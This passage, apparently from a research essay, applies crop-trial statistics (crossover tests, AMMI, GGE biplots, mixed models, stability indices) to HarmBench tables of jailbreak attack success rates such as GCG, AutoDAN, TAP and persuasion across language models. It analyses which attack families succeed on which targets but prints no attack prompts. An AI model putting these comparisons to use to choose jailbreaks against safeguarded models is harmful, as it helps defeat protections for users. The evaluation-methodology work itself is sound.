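HarmBench has enough requests per cell for a rough count. Applying Gail and Simon's test to GCG, AutoDAN and TAP on the 19 open models that faced all three, and treating the cells as independent, gives these results:

| Attacks compared | Pairs of models | Order reversed | Pass the test singly | Pass after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG and AutoDAN | 171 | 90 | 42 | 12 |
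| GCG and TAP | 171 | 70 | 40 | 5 |
| AutoDAN and TAP | 171 | 78 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 513 | 238 | 122 | 25 |

About half of the 238 observed reversals pass the test before correction for 513 comparisons, and 25 pass after it. All 25 involve R2D2 or one of the three Llama 2 models, which supports the claim that the large reversals come from a few models with special training.

But 39 of the 122 involve only the other 15 models. There are 315 comparisons among those models, so we would expect at most about 16 false alarms on average. Some of their crossovers are therefore probably real, even though none is large enough to pass the strict correction.

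HarmBench's request types allow a second check. Of the 400 text requests, 200 stand alone, 100 come with a background passage that the model has to use, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. The three attacks and 19 models produce 218 reversals on the stand-alone requests, and 155 of these (71 percent) recur in the same direction on the requests with background. If noise had caused all the reversals, only about a quarter should recur. Without R2D2 and the Llama 2 models, 62 out of 100 recur.

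This is good evidence that most of the reversals don't depend on which requests Mazeika and colleagues chose. It is weaker evidence that the reversals don't come from measurement, because both sets of results share the same attack settings and judge, and an error in either could affect both sets.

### What the tests miss

A crossover may be real even if Gail and Simon's test doesn't detect it. Boos and colleagues considered a clinical trial with ten centres, large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the treatment's average effect. They calculated that if the treatment does as much harm at two of the centres as it does good on average, the test has at most a 35 percent chance of detecting the crossover. In one of their simulations, with five groups of patients, the standard test for interaction gave a positive result 77 percent of the time, and Gail and Simon's test only 4 percent.

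The tests detect crossovers well when there are large effects in both directions, and poorly when many modest effects point one way and only one or two point the other, as when an attack leads on most targets and trails on a few. Finding no significant crossover in a small table is therefore little reason to conclude that the ranking holds everywhere.

A crop-trial manual from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, recommends significance levels of 10 or 20 percent when comparing the top variety with others, because breeders lose yield if they overlook a good variety. A red-teamer who drops an attack because it usually comes second may similarly be overlooking a good attack.

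Boos and colleagues suggest measuring the interaction instead of only testing for it. Applied to two attacks, their measure would be

interaction magnitude = standard deviation of A's lead across targets ÷ average lead

with sampling error removed from the numerator and the sign of the average ignored. If the leads follow a normal distribution, a value of 0.5 means that the order reverses on about 2 percent of targets, and a value of 1 means about 16 percent. For tree search and persuasion on Franco's three models, it is about 0.6, which implies a reversal on roughly one model in twenty. Three models are far too few to trust that estimate, but it is more informative than reporting that no reversal occurred.

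### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives an example from lung cancer. Compared with people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, the risk was 21.7 times as high for smokers, 10.2 times as high for people exposed to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high for people with both exposures. If the excess risks added, the last figure would be 30.9, and if the relative risks multiplied, it would be 221.3. The observed risk is higher than the additive prediction, though not significantly so, and much lower than the multiplicative one.

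Franco's results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 change in a similar way:

| | Tree search | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on Opus 4.8, % | 8.52 | 3.00 |
| ASR on Fable 5, % | 5.02 | 0.42 |
| Fall in points | 3.50 | 2.58 |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.57 | 1.99 |

Fable 5 improves on Opus 4.8 more against tree search when measured in percentage points, but more against persuasion when measured in log-odds (the logit scale). This is because a change in log-odds at low success rates mostly reflects the ratio between the two models' rates. Tree search's success rate fell by about two fifths, while persuasion's fell by six sevenths.

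Since the interaction changes direction between the two scales, it should vanish on some scale in between. Raising each percentage to the power 0.8 nearly removes it, with falls of 1.92 and 1.91. Berrington de González and Cox call such an interaction removable. They warn against removing it by using a scale that nobody can interpret, and a percentage to the power 0.8 is such a scale.

No change of scale can remove a crossover. If A has a higher ASR than B on one target and a lower one on another, any increasing transformation of the rates keeps both orders. Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example in which one kind of hormone therapy was associated with 1.54 times the usual risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and 0.67 times the usual risk in obese women. These associations run in opposite directions on any scale.

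A ranking by averages can change with the scale. Suppose attack A succeeds on 10 percent of requests against each of two targets, and attack B succeeds on 1 percent against one and 21 percent against the other. B has the higher average success rate (11 percent versus 10 percent) but the lower average log-odds (−2.96 versus −2.20). Two testers with the same results could therefore disagree about which attack is stronger overall.

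The evidence for a crossover can also depend on how a study measures the effect. Boos and colleagues reuse data from a clinical trial in which the treatment difference has one sign in the first of four patient groups and the opposite sign in the other three. Gail and Simon's test gives a p-value of about 0.09 when the outcome is the share of patients free of disease after three years, and about 0.03 when it is the relative rate at which patients relapse or die.

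Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many harmful answers a change prevents. Across the 7,826 requests, tree search succeeded 274 fewer times on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8, and persuasion succeeded 202 fewer times. Log-odds are more useful for studying how a model resists each attack, because a fall from 3 percent to 0.4 percent can't look large in percentage points. Berrington de González and Cox also caution that counting only reversals as interaction would overlook differences of this kind, some of which matter in practice.

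### Floors, ceilings and the mixed model

Gaps measured in percentage points shrink near a floor or a ceiling, and the ceiling can be well below 100 percent. HarmBench counts a response to one of its 100 copyright requests as a success only if it contains the protected text, which Koala 7B never produced under any attack. AutoDAN succeeded against Zephyr 7B on 97.5 percent of stand-alone requests, 96 percent of requests with background and 9 percent of copyright requests. Its overall attack success rate was 75 percent, which is therefore close to the maximum for these models. Converting the rate to log-odds wouldn't correct for this, because the ceiling on that scale is still 100 percent.

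Log-odds also fail at exactly zero, where they are infinite. GCG broke none of the 200 stand-alone requests on R2D2. A binomial mixed model avoids both problems by working with the individual successes and failures. For attack a, target t and request r, it sets

log-odds of success = μ + α(a) + β(t) + γ(a, t) + ρ(r)

The first four terms are those of the earlier table model, now in log-odds, and ρ(r) is how readily models answer request r. The model treats the interactions γ(a, t) as random draws from a distribution and estimates their variance. The estimate for a cell with two successes in 50 attempts then moves towards the value the main effects predict, while the estimate for a cell with thousands of attempts hardly moves. This makes false crossovers between cells with few attempts less likely. If different attacks work better on different kinds of request, the model also needs a term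 for each combination of attack and request.

Yang (2007), in *Crossover Genotype-Environment Interactions under Mixed Models*, describes a crossover test for crop trials that allows some effects to be fixed and others random. Earlier tests required all effects to be fixed or all to be random. Most attack-by-model tables would fit the mixed case if the tester cares about particular attacks and uses the targets to represent models in general. However, the targets are seldom a random sample. Berrington de González and Cox make the same point about hospitals in a trial, and advise listing the results for each hospital when there are too few hospitals to estimate the extra variance reliably.

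A simpler calculation in percentage points shows how much of the interaction comes from sampling error. In the 19-model HarmBench table, the interaction sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom is about 126. Sampling error over 400 requests contributes about 5 of this, or 4 percent. For the 15 models other than R2D2 and the Llama 2 models, the figures are about 36 and 6, so sampling error accounts for a sixth. With only 50 requests per cell, sampling error would contribute more than 40, which is more than the total of 36 observed for those 15 models.

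### Unequal spread and imperfect correlation

The interaction between two targets can be split into a part from unequal spread, where the gaps between attacks are wider on one target than on the other, and a part from imperfect correlation between the two targets' rates. Iowa State University's *G x E* (2021), a teaching text for plant breeders, classifies interactions by the same two parts.

The split follows from the formula for the variance of a difference. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the attacks' success rates on the two targets, and r the correlation between those rates. The variance of the difference between an attack's two rates is

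s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂ = (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁·s₂(1 − r)

With two targets, an attack's two residuals are plus and minus half of its difference from the average difference. Squaring and adding them gives half the squared difference, so the interaction variance is half of the expression above:

interaction variance = ½(s₁ − s₂)² + s₁·s₂(1 − r)

The first part is zero when the attacks' rates are equally spread out on both targets. The second is zero when the correlation is perfect, which means that the rates on one target are a rising straight-line function of the rates on the other, so the order can't change. Only the second part can involve rank reversals, but it can be nonzero without any, because two sets of rates in the same order can still have a correlation below 1 if the relationship is curved.

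Ding (2008), writing about forest trees, credits Robertson with first partitioning the genotype-by-environment interaction, in 1959. Muir, Nyquist and Xu later published methods for separating the part due to unequal variances, in *Alternative partitioning of the genotype-by-environment interaction* (1992).

Applying the formula to all 16 of HarmBench's text methods, including the plain request, gives very different results for three pairs of models:

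| Pair of models | Correlation | Part from unequal spread | Part from imperfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B | 0.97 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B | 0.66 | 43 | 58 |
| Llama 2 7B and R2D2 | −0.14 | 67 | 223 |

The two Vicuna models have almost no interaction. Between Llama 2 and Vicuna, over two fifths of the interaction arises because most attacks score close to zero on Llama 2, which leaves little room for their scores to differ. A tester who looked only at the total interaction would overestimate how much the ranking changes. Between Llama 2 and R2D2, more than three quarters of the interaction comes from imperfect correlation. The correlation is negative, so knowing which attacks work on one model doesn't help in picking attacks for the other.

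Sampling error also lowers the correlation, because it affects each cell separately. With small samples, part of the apparent change in order is noise, which the tester should subtract before using the formula.

### Repeating the table

Rerunning the whole table is the most direct way to find out how many reversals are real. Ding distinguishes repeatable interactions from ones that come and go, and regards only the repeatable ones as useful to breeders. In a trial of 18 bread wheats at 31 Italian locations over three years, reported in the FAO manual, the variance component was 0.043 for interactions that stayed with a location from year to year and 0.179 for those specific to one location in one year. A breeder who saw a variety do unusually well at a location in a single season would usually have been wrong to expect the same again.

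Nothing comparable seems to exist for attacks on language models. A tester could run ten attacks on ten targets twice, with the same judge and attempt budget but new random starts and a new sample of requests. Each run would contain 2,025 sets of four cells. The tester would list the crossovers in the first run and count how many recur in the second. Because the second run plays no part in choosing the crossovers, searching the first for striking results would not bias that count.

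If vulnerability depends on the particular pairing of attack and model, many large crossovers should recur, including some between models with ordinary training. If robustness is general, few should recur, and those should mostly involve close rates or models trained against particular attacks. If the reversals are mainly noise, at most about a quarter should recur. A judge's errors on a particular pairing would appear in both runs, so the tester would also need to grade both sets of responses with a second judge and have people check the responses behind any crossover the judges disagree about.

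## How crop trials model the pattern of interaction

A crossover that recurs when testers rerun the table is real, but red-teamers can plan around it only if they can predict it. If the interaction follows a simple pattern, they could predict the cells from a few numbers for each attack and each target. Otherwise, they have to run an attack on a target to learn how well it works there. The three views imply different patterns. If robustness is general, the interaction should be small or should follow a target's overall weakness. If vulnerability depends on the particular pair of attack and target, the interaction should follow the attack's mechanism. If the reversals come from measurement, it should follow the testing conditions.

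Crop scientists have modelled such patterns since the 1930s. No one seems to have published work applying their models to tests of language models. The attack figures below are therefore new calculations from the success rates that Mazeika and colleagues published, starting with the 3-by-3 table of GCG, TAP and AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and R2D2.

### One line for each attack

The oldest model uses a field's average yield as a measure of how good the field is. Yates and Cochran developed it in 1938, and Finlay and Wilkinson's version of 1963 became one of the best known. For attacks, the equivalent measure is a target's average ASR under all the attacks, which shows how weak the target is in general. Each attack then gets a straight line:

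y(a, t) = m(a) + b(a) × β(t) + d(a, t)

Here m(a) is the attack's average, β(t) is the target's main effect, b(a) is the slope and d(a, t) is the cell's distance from the line. An attack with a slope of 1 rises and falls with the average of all attacks. An attack with a steeper slope gains more than average on weak targets, and one with a shallower slope loses less on robust targets. The line explains the part of the interaction equal to (b(a) − 1) × β(t) and leaves d(a, t) unexplained.

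| | Slope | Interaction sum of squares | Share explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.91 | 856 | 1% |
| TAP | 0.67 | 1,098 | 11% |
| AutoDAN | 1.42 | 205 | 98% |
| All three | | 2,159 | 15% |

According to the FAO's crop-trial manual, a slope near 1 indicates little interaction. This is badly wrong for GCG, which accounts for 40 percent of the interaction. GCG does 18 points better on Llama than the main effects predict and 23 points worse on R2D2. Both targets have below-average ASRs, and no straight line can fit both results and the high rate on Vicuna.

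Eberhart and Russell dealt with this in 1966 by adding a second statistic, the variance around the line:

S²(a) = [sum of d(a, t)² ÷ (number of targets − 2)] − sampling variance of a cell

They call an entry stable if its slope is 1 and S² is zero. S² is about 843 for GCG, 969 for TAP and 1 for AutoDAN, so GCG no longer counts as stable. But S² only measures how far an entry's results fall from its fitted line, and doesn't help predict the next cell.

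The slopes explain only 15 percent of the interaction, which is poor even for such a small table. They use two of the interaction's four degrees of freedom, so a measure of the targets unrelated to the interaction would explain half of it on average. The lines also predict that TAP is the best attack on Llama, with an ASR of 27 percent, but TAP reached 9.3 percent and GCG reached 32.5 percent. They predict an ASR below zero for AutoDAN on Llama.

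A larger set of targets tests the regression more fairly. On the 19 open models tested with all three attacks, the slopes are 0.76 for GCG, 0.86 for TAP and 1.39 for AutoDAN, and they explain 32 percent of the interaction, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. Excluding a single target, R2D2, roughly doubles the share explained, to 65 percent, because R2D2's training against GCG made it robust in a way that its average doesn't show.

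Most of that 65 percent comes from the contrast between the three Llama 2 models and the rest. Leaving those three out too barely changes the slopes, but the slopes then explain only 14 percent of the interaction among the remaining 15 models, whose averages are close together. The FAO manual advises caution when a single location supplies an extreme average, and three models from one family are not much better than a single model. The manual also describes the situation that R2D2 creates for the method, where one factor drives the average and another drives the interaction.

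The method is also partly circular. With three attacks, each one makes up a third of the average used to predict it, so an attack whose results vary widely pulls its own slope above 1. Averaging over many other attacks would reduce this problem.

### Axes in place of averages

AMMI, which stands for additive main effects and multiplicative interaction, doesn't assume that the interaction follows general weakness. It takes out the main effects and then looks for whatever pattern best fits the residuals:

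y(a, t) = μ + α(a) + β(t) + λ₁u₁(a)v₁(t) + λ₂u₂(a)v₂(t) + … + remainder

Singular value decomposition finds the pattern. It gives each attack a score u₁ and each target a score v₁, chosen so that their products, scaled by a common factor λ₁, come as close as possible to the residuals. These scores form the first axis. The second axis fits what the first leaves over in the same way, and further axes follow until nothing remains. Statisticians worked out the method between the 1950s and 1970s, and a 1992 monograph by the crop scientist Hugh Gauch popularized it.

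It is usual to multiply both sets of scores by the square root of λ₁, so that an attack's score times a target's score gives the predicted interaction directly. In the 3-by-3 table this produces:

| | Average ASR, % | Score on first axis |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 34.5 | +4.26 |
| TAP | 40.4 | −4.97 |
| AutoDAN | 27.8 | +0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1 | +2.92 |
| Vicuna 7B | 60.8 | +2.45 |
| R2D2 | 27.8 | −5.37 |

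The standard AMMI plot graphs these two columns, with the average on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical. An attack succeeds more often than the averages suggest against targets on the same side of zero, and less often against those on the opposite side. GCG and R2D2 are on opposite sides, and the product of their scores gives a predicted residual of −22.9 points, close to the actual −22.5. An attack with a score near zero has little interaction with any target on this axis.

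The first axis accounts for 87 percent of the interaction, far more than the slopes do, and separates R2D2 from the other two targets. But it fits AutoDAN poorly, which the slopes fit well. With one axis, the model predicts success rates against Vicuna of 56 percent for AutoDAN and 72 percent for GCG. The actual rates are 66.0 and 65.5 percent, so the prediction for AutoDAN is off by about four standard errors.

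### How many axes to keep

The 87 percent is less impressive than it looks. By the usual count, from Gollob (1968), axis number n uses

number of attacks + number of targets − 1 − 2n

degrees of freedom. The first axis therefore uses three of the four available here. It is also chosen to fit the table as closely as possible, so it will look important in any table.

*Significance and Stability Analysis of Genotype-Environment Interaction using GxEStat* (2026), which presents software for crop trials, describes a test that allows for this and credits it to Forkman and Piepho. The tester generates tables of random noise and compares the size of their axes with those of the real table. For tables with three rows or three columns, the result for the first axis can be calculated exactly. In a 3-by-3 table of pure noise, the first axis accounts for 89 percent of the interaction on average, and for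 at least 87 percent in about two-thirds of such tables.

This means that a table this small will appear to have one dominant axis whatever its interaction is like. The interaction itself isn't noise, since sampling error accounts for less than 1 percent of it.

With repeated measurements, the tester can use cross-validation to test how many axes predict best. As the FAO manual describes it, the tester randomly splits each variety's repeated plots at each place into two parts, fits models with no axes, one axis, two axes and so on to the first part, and checks their predictions against the second. The first few axes usually improve the predictions because they capture a real pattern, and later ones make them worse because they mostly capture noise.

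Krishnamurthy, Lokeshkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Additive main effects and multiplicative interaction for grain yield of rice*, did this for 19 kinds of rice in nine trials on salty or alkaline soil:

| Axes kept | Typical prediction error, kg per hectare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 751.5 |
| 2 | 735.6 |
| 3 | 734.9 |
| 4 | 722.2 |
| 5 | 730.0 |
| All 8 | 751.4 |

Keeping all eight axes amounts to using the raw averages. Four axes predicted best, while a single axis did no better than the raw averages even though it accounted for 48 percent of the interaction. The improvement of about 4 percent understates the gain in accuracy, because the plots used for checking have random errors that no model could predict.

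Significance tests can select a different number of axes. For the same rice data, the FR test also kept four axes, while Gollob's older test kept six. According to the FAO manual, Gollob's test keeps too many, and cross-validation tends to keep too few because it fits the models to only part of the data. The manual recommends FR, which checks whether the interaction left over after each axis is larger than random error. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose their best varieties with the two-axis model, despite their own result.

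HarmBench doesn't provide repeated runs, but its types of request allow a rough check. The residuals of the 3-by-3 table for the 200 stand-alone requests can be used to predict those for the 100 requests with a background passage. The typical error is 18.5 points with no axes, 13.5 with one and 9.6 with both, so the second axis carries real information. This is plausible because each cell has hundreds of requests, which leaves little noise to remove. AMMI should help more with tables like the one in *Jailbreak Foundry*, which is larger but has far fewer requests per cell.

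Predictions from such models have worked for crops in some places. The FAO manual reports unpublished results in which choosing the best two varieties for each location by modelled yields gave gains 4 to 5 percent higher than choosing them by observed yields. In northern Italy, lucerne varieties that AMMI matched to particular areas later yielded 6 percent more in one area and 3 percent more in another than the varieties recommended for all areas.

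### The same targets with sixteen attacks

Three attacks are too few to show whether the axis is related to any property of the attacks. HarmBench ran all 16 of its text methods on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and R2D2. In this larger table, the slopes explain 25 percent of the interaction and the first AMMI axis explains 78 percent. Noise would produce a first axis at least that large about 8 percent of the time, so there is some, but not strong, evidence of a dominant pattern.

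The axis again sets R2D2 against the other two targets, almost exactly, so an attack's score depends only on how far its result on R2D2 departs from what the main effects predict. The nine largest departures are:

| Attack | Residual on R2D2, points |
|---|---|
| GCG | −24.5 |
| GCG, transferred from other models | −22.4 |
| GCG, one string for many requests | −19.8 |
| AutoPrompt | −15.7 |
| Persuasion | +13.5 |
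| PAIR | +15.5 |
| Few-shot prompting | +17.9 |
| TAP, transferred from other models | +18.1 |
| TAP | +24.9 |

The first four attacks search for a string of tokens to add to the request. In the other five, a language model writes the prompts. The remaining seven methods are all within 6.4 points of zero.

One would expect this kind of pattern if vulnerability depends on mechanism. Someone who knew only how the three versions of GCG did on these targets could have guessed that AutoPrompt would do badly on R2D2. But three other methods that search for tokens are near the middle of the axis, mainly because they are weak on every target and had little success to lose on R2D2. The axis also depends on a single, specially trained target. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, two attacks with the same classification had opposite results on GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so mechanism may predict much less when the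 targets have ordinary training.

### The GGE biplot

A farmer choosing a variety for one field doesn't care how good the field is, since that is the same for every variety. Weikai Yan and colleagues drew on this point in 2000 when they introduced the GGE biplot, named for genotype plus genotype-by-environment interaction. It takes out only the environment's average and keeps the entry's main effect and the interaction together:

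y(a, t) − average of target t = p₁(a)q₁(t) + p₂(a)q₂(t) + remainder

The scores again come from a singular value decomposition. On a single graph, each attack is a point with coordinates p₁ and p₂, and each target is a point with coordinates q₁ and q₂. In the 3-by-3 table, the two axes account for 82 and 18 percent of the variation that remains after subtracting each target's average.

| | First axis | Second axis |
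|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| TAP | −5.2 | 1.2 |
| AutoDAN | 1.1 | −3.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| R2D2 | −6.2 | 1.1 |

The difference between an attack's score on a target and the average attack's score on that target is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates, where "their" refers to the attack and the target. For GCG on Llama, this gives 4.1 × 1.9 + 2.5 × 4.3, or about 18 points above average. The best attack for a target is the one farthest from the origin in the target's direction. Attack scores differ widely on targets far from the origin, such as R2D2, and much less on Vicuna, which is close to it.

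A reader can find the winning attack for every target by joining the outermost attacks into a polygon and drawing a line from the origin at right angles to each side. These lines divide the graph into sectors, and the attack at the polygon's corner in each sector wins on the targets in that sector. Llama is in GCG's sector, R2D2 is in TAP's, and Vicuna is just inside AutoDAN's.

The graph's sectors can mislead because they do not show the size of an attack's lead. AutoDAN leads GCG by only half a point on Vicuna, but the graph places Vicuna in AutoDAN's sector just as it places R2D2 in TAP's, where the lead is 44 points.

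The first axis can also help separate changes in the size of the gap between attacks from changes in their order. If it were the only axis, the gap between attacks A and B on target t would be [p₁(A) − p₁(B)] × q₁(t), which can change sign between targets only if q₁ does. When all the targets have first-axis scores of the same sign, that axis preserves the order, and any crossovers come from later axes. In the 3-by-3 table, R2D2's first-axis score has the opposite sign to those of the other two targets, so the first axis reverses the order.

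With all 16 methods, the three targets have the same sign on the first axis, which accounts for 58 percent of the variation and mostly measures an attack's general strength. The second axis accounts for 38 percent and contrasts R2D2 with the other two targets. The targets are the same as before, but the larger table includes weak attacks that do badly on all of them, which makes the rankings look more consistent. Testing many weak attacks therefore gives more support to the view that attacks have a general strength than testing only the best ones.

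### The dispute between AMMI and GGE

Supporters of the two methods argued for years in the journal *Crop Science*. *GGE biplot vs. AMMI analysis of genotype-by-environment data* (Yan, Kang and colleagues, 2007) defended GGE after a supporter of AMMI questioned its legitimacy. GGE's supporters argue that people choose varieties by total performance in a given place, so a graph should show the main effect and the interaction together. They also point out that a two-axis GGE biplot always shows more of this combined variation than an AMMI graph with one interaction axis.

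In *Statistical Analysis of Yield Trials by AMMI and GGE*, Gauch, Piepho and Annicchiarico (2008) replied that AMMI with two interaction axes always captures more of the combined variation than GGE with two axes. They also argued that when GGE's second axis is mostly noise, its biplot can be less accurate than even AMMI with one axis. AMMI also separates an attack's general strength from its interaction with particular targets, and the two may call for different decisions. A generally strong attack belongs in every test, whereas one that is strong only through interaction belongs in tests of particular targets.

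Both claims about captured variation follow from the algebra. AMMI uses one dimension for the main effect before it adds any interaction axes. With one interaction axis, it therefore has two dimensions, like the GGE biplot, but both GGE dimensions are chosen for the best fit. With two interaction axes, AMMI has three dimensions. For the 16 methods on three targets, AMMI with one interaction axis captures 88 percent of the variation, GGE with two axes captures 96 percent, and AMMI with two interaction axes captures 100 percent.

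The rice trial shows that a method can capture more of the table without predicting better, so these percentages aren't enough to decide which method to use. The choice depends more on what the evaluator wants to know. GGE suits a red-teamer who wants to find the best attack for each target. AMMI suits someone who wants to know how much of an attack's success comes from its general strength and how much from its match with a particular target.

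The choice between AMMI and GGE can change the recommendation. *Grain yield stability and genotype by environment interaction of quality protein maize* (Beyene, Wegary and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 50 hybrids at six places in Ethiopia in 2022. An index based on the first two AMMI axes picked four hybrids as stable and high-yielding, and the GGE biplot picked three different ones. Beyene and colleagues conclude that GGE was the most effective method, but they didn't check either list against a later season. The two AMMI axes also left out a third of the interaction, although all five possible axes were statistically significant.

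Yang, Crossa and colleagues (2009), in *Biplot Analysis of Genotype × Environment Interaction*, object to how people use both methods. A biplot shows estimates without margins of error, so they regard it as a description of one table that can't justify a decision by itself. Their example is a trial of 18 winter wheats at nine places in Ontario. Earlier papers, including the one by Yan and colleagues, had used its biplot to divide the places into two groups, each with a different winning variety. Yang and colleagues resampled the varieties 10,000 times to get margins of error for the scores. The margins for the two groups overlapped, and so did the margins for the two winners.

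Those margins may be too wide. The sign of an axis is arbitrary, so unless the analyst aligns the axes across samples, some will come out reversed and spread the scores to both sides of zero. One variety with a score of 1.45 has a margin from −1.72 to 1.76, which looks like the result of such reversals. Overlapping margins are also weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference. But direct tests also found few crossovers in this trial, with a significant one in between 3.9 and 12.2 percent of its 5,508 sets of two varieties and two places, depending on the test.

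Yang and colleagues cite a study of wheat trials in Alberta from 1981 to 2002 in which the first two GGE axes were significant every year, but the pattern of which variety won where did not repeat from year to year. Those two axes captured between 45 and 83 percent of the variation. As a rough rule, they suggest trusting a biplot only if its two axes capture more than 60 percent of the variation that GGE models, and if that variation is more than 10 percent of the total in the table. The 16-method HarmBench table easily meets both conditions, but the rule checks the quality of the biplot, not whether the pattern would hold on new targets.

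### Random effects and missing cells

Singular value decomposition needs a complete table, but attack-by-model tables are rarely complete. HarmBench's table of text methods covers 29 models and 16 methods, and 76 of its 464 cells are empty, mostly for closed models. AMMI and GGE also treat every score as a fixed quantity to estimate, even if the entries are a sample from a larger population.

Factor-analytic mixed models deal with both problems. Yang and colleagues trace them to work by Piepho in 1998 and by Smith, Cullis and Thompson in 2002. With two factors, the model for the true ASR is

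g(a, t) = μ(t) + x₁(a)δ₁(t) + x₂(a)δ₂(t) + η(a, t)

This looks like the GGE formula, but the attack scores x₁ and x₂ are now random draws with a variance of 1, and η is a random remainder particular to the cell. The model estimates how strongly each target responds to each factor, δ₁ and δ₂. From these it gets the covariance between any two targets s and t:

covariance = δ₁(s)δ₁(t) + δ₂(s)δ₂(t)

If an attack has not been tested on a target, the model predicts the result from the attack's results on related targets. It also pulls scores based on little data towards the average, so an attack needs more than a few lucky results to stand out. On the Ontario wheat data, an analysis based on this model left only 30 significant crossovers, or 0.5 percent of the sets of four.

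The formula provides a check on whether one factor is enough. With a single factor, the correlation between two targets is the product of two numbers, one for each target. The product of the three correlations among three targets then includes each target's number twice, so it can't be negative. Across the 16 HarmBench methods, the correlations are 0.66 between Llama and Vicuna, 0.26 between Vicuna and R2D2, and −0.14 between Llama and R2D2. Their product is negative, which suggests that one factor isn't enough. The evidence is weak, though, because a true correlation of 0.17 between Llama and R2D2 would fit a single factor, and with 16 attacks the observed −0.14 is only slightly more than one standard error from that value.

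The predictions for empty cells rest on a questionable assumption here. The statistical model can estimate how GCG performs on open models and extend that estimate to closed ones through attacks that ran on both. If closed models resist GCG for reasons specific to them, such as filters, no result in the table would show it. Treating three targets as a random sample also has little value. Yang and colleagues cite a suggestion that a factor should have more than ten levels before an analyst treats it as random, and they favour these statistical models mainly for early trials with many candidate varieties.

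Like the scores, the entries' slopes in the older regression can be treated as random draws. *The Multiplicative Mixed Model with the mumm R package* (2018) follows a 1997 proposal by Piepho that does this, with a separate term for interaction that the lines don't explain. A slope estimated from a few targets would then move towards 1.

*Bayesian Additive Main Effects and Multiplicative Interaction Models using Tensor Regression* (2023) presents another extension of AMMI, which allows more than two factors. In a red-teaming study, the third factor could be the judge, and each axis would then be a product of an attack score, a target score and a judge score. This would help test the view that reversals come from measurement. If that view is right, different judges should have very different scores on the largest axes.

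### Successes and failures instead of percentages

All these models were made for yields, which have no upper limit and similar random errors from plot to plot. An ASR stays between 0 and 100 percent, and its sampling error shrinks near either end. The product terms of AMMI can instead go into the binomial mixed model described earlier:

log-odds of success = μ + α(a) + β(t) + λ₁u₁(a)v₁(t) + … + ρ(r)

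where ρ(r) is again how readily models answer request r. The predictions can then never fall below zero or exceed 100 percent.

The pattern of interaction may change with the scale. If the nine rates in the 3-by-3 table are converted to log-odds before the decomposition, the first axis accounts for 76 percent of the interaction and mainly contrasts GCG with AutoDAN, instead of GCG with TAP. Among the targets, it contrasts Llama with R2D2, and Vicuna is near zero. The order of the attacks on each target stays the same, but a red-teamer would now look elsewhere for an explanation.

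Much of this change comes from one cell. AutoDAN succeeded on 2 of 400 requests to Llama. One success fewer would lower its log-odds there from −5.3 to −6.0, whereas one fewer on Vicuna would lower them by about 0.01. A binomial fit accounts for this by weighting each cell by its information, which is proportional to n × p(1 − p), so the Vicuna cell would get about 45 times as much weight as the Llama cell. Converting the rates to log-odds and then running ordinary AMMI gives both cells the same weight, so the least certain number in the table shapes the main axis.

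### From a pattern to a prediction

AMMI and GGE can describe only targets already in the table, because a new target has no score until someone has run several attacks on it. Finlay and Wilkinson's lines need only the new target's average ASR, but measuring that also requires running attacks.

Factorial regression replaces the unknown scores with properties that can be measured in advance, such as rainfall:

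γ(a, t) = c(a) + r₁(a)V₁(t) + r₂(a)V₂(t) + … + d(a, t)

V₁ and V₂ are known properties of the environment, c(a) is a constant for each entry, and r₁ and r₂ measure how strongly the entry responds to each property. The FAO manual applies both this model and the straight-line model to the same set of Italian wheats. Under the straight-line model, the variety D 3415 is recommended for places with low average yields. When rainfall replaces average yield, D 3415 isn't the best choice at any level of rain, so two reasonable models of the same trials lead to different planting recommendations.

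For language models, the natural property to try is the kind of attack each developer used in safety training. HarmBench can't test this well because R2D2 is the only target known to have trained against GCG, so any other peculiarity of R2D2 would explain its results equally well. The FAO manual warns of the same problem in fields, where soil acidity may appear to cause an interaction that unmeasured aluminium actually causes. To isolate the effect of training against token-search attacks, a tester would need several base models, each trained with and without exposure to them, and could then check whether the interaction changes in the same way every time.

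## What a stable vulnerability is, and whether the average or the worst case counts

Even when a statistical model of the interaction fits well, testers usually publish only one or two numbers for each attack or model. Which numbers are best depends on which of the three views is right. If robustness is general, an average loses little information. If vulnerability belongs to the attack-model pair, an average can hide the one attack that breaks an otherwise safe model. If measurement errors are common, a summary that depends on a single cell is risky. Crop scientists have the same problem when summarising varieties, and they disagree on what makes a variety stable.

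### Two meanings of stability

A crop variety has static stability if it yields the same everywhere, and dynamic stability if its yield rises and falls in step with the average of all varieties. An attack with static stability might succeed on 40 percent of requests to every target. An attack with dynamic stability might succeed on 10 percent of requests to a robust target and 70 percent to a weak one, as long as its success rate differed from the average attack's by the same amount on both.

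An attack can't have both kinds of stability unless all the targets are equally weak on average. FAO's *Measures of yield stability and reliability* points out that a constant yield implies a large interaction when the environments differ widely. In the additive model, an attack with the same ASR everywhere must have γ(a, t) = −β(t), so its interaction cancels each target's main effect.

Attackers benefit from static stability if the constant rate is high. If a tester can run only one attack but wants to know how targets compare under attacks in general, they need dynamic stability.

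### Five indices for three attacks

Pour-Aboughadareh and colleagues collect the formulas that breeders use, and most of them apply directly to attacks. Let e be the number of targets and k the number of attacks. The oldest index, from 1917, is the variance of an attack's results across targets, which is zero under perfect static stability:

S²(a) = sum over targets of [y(a, t) − average of attack a]² ÷ (e − 1)

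Wricke's ecovalence (1962) measures dynamic stability by adding up the attack's squared residuals:

W²(a) = sum over targets of γ(a, t)²

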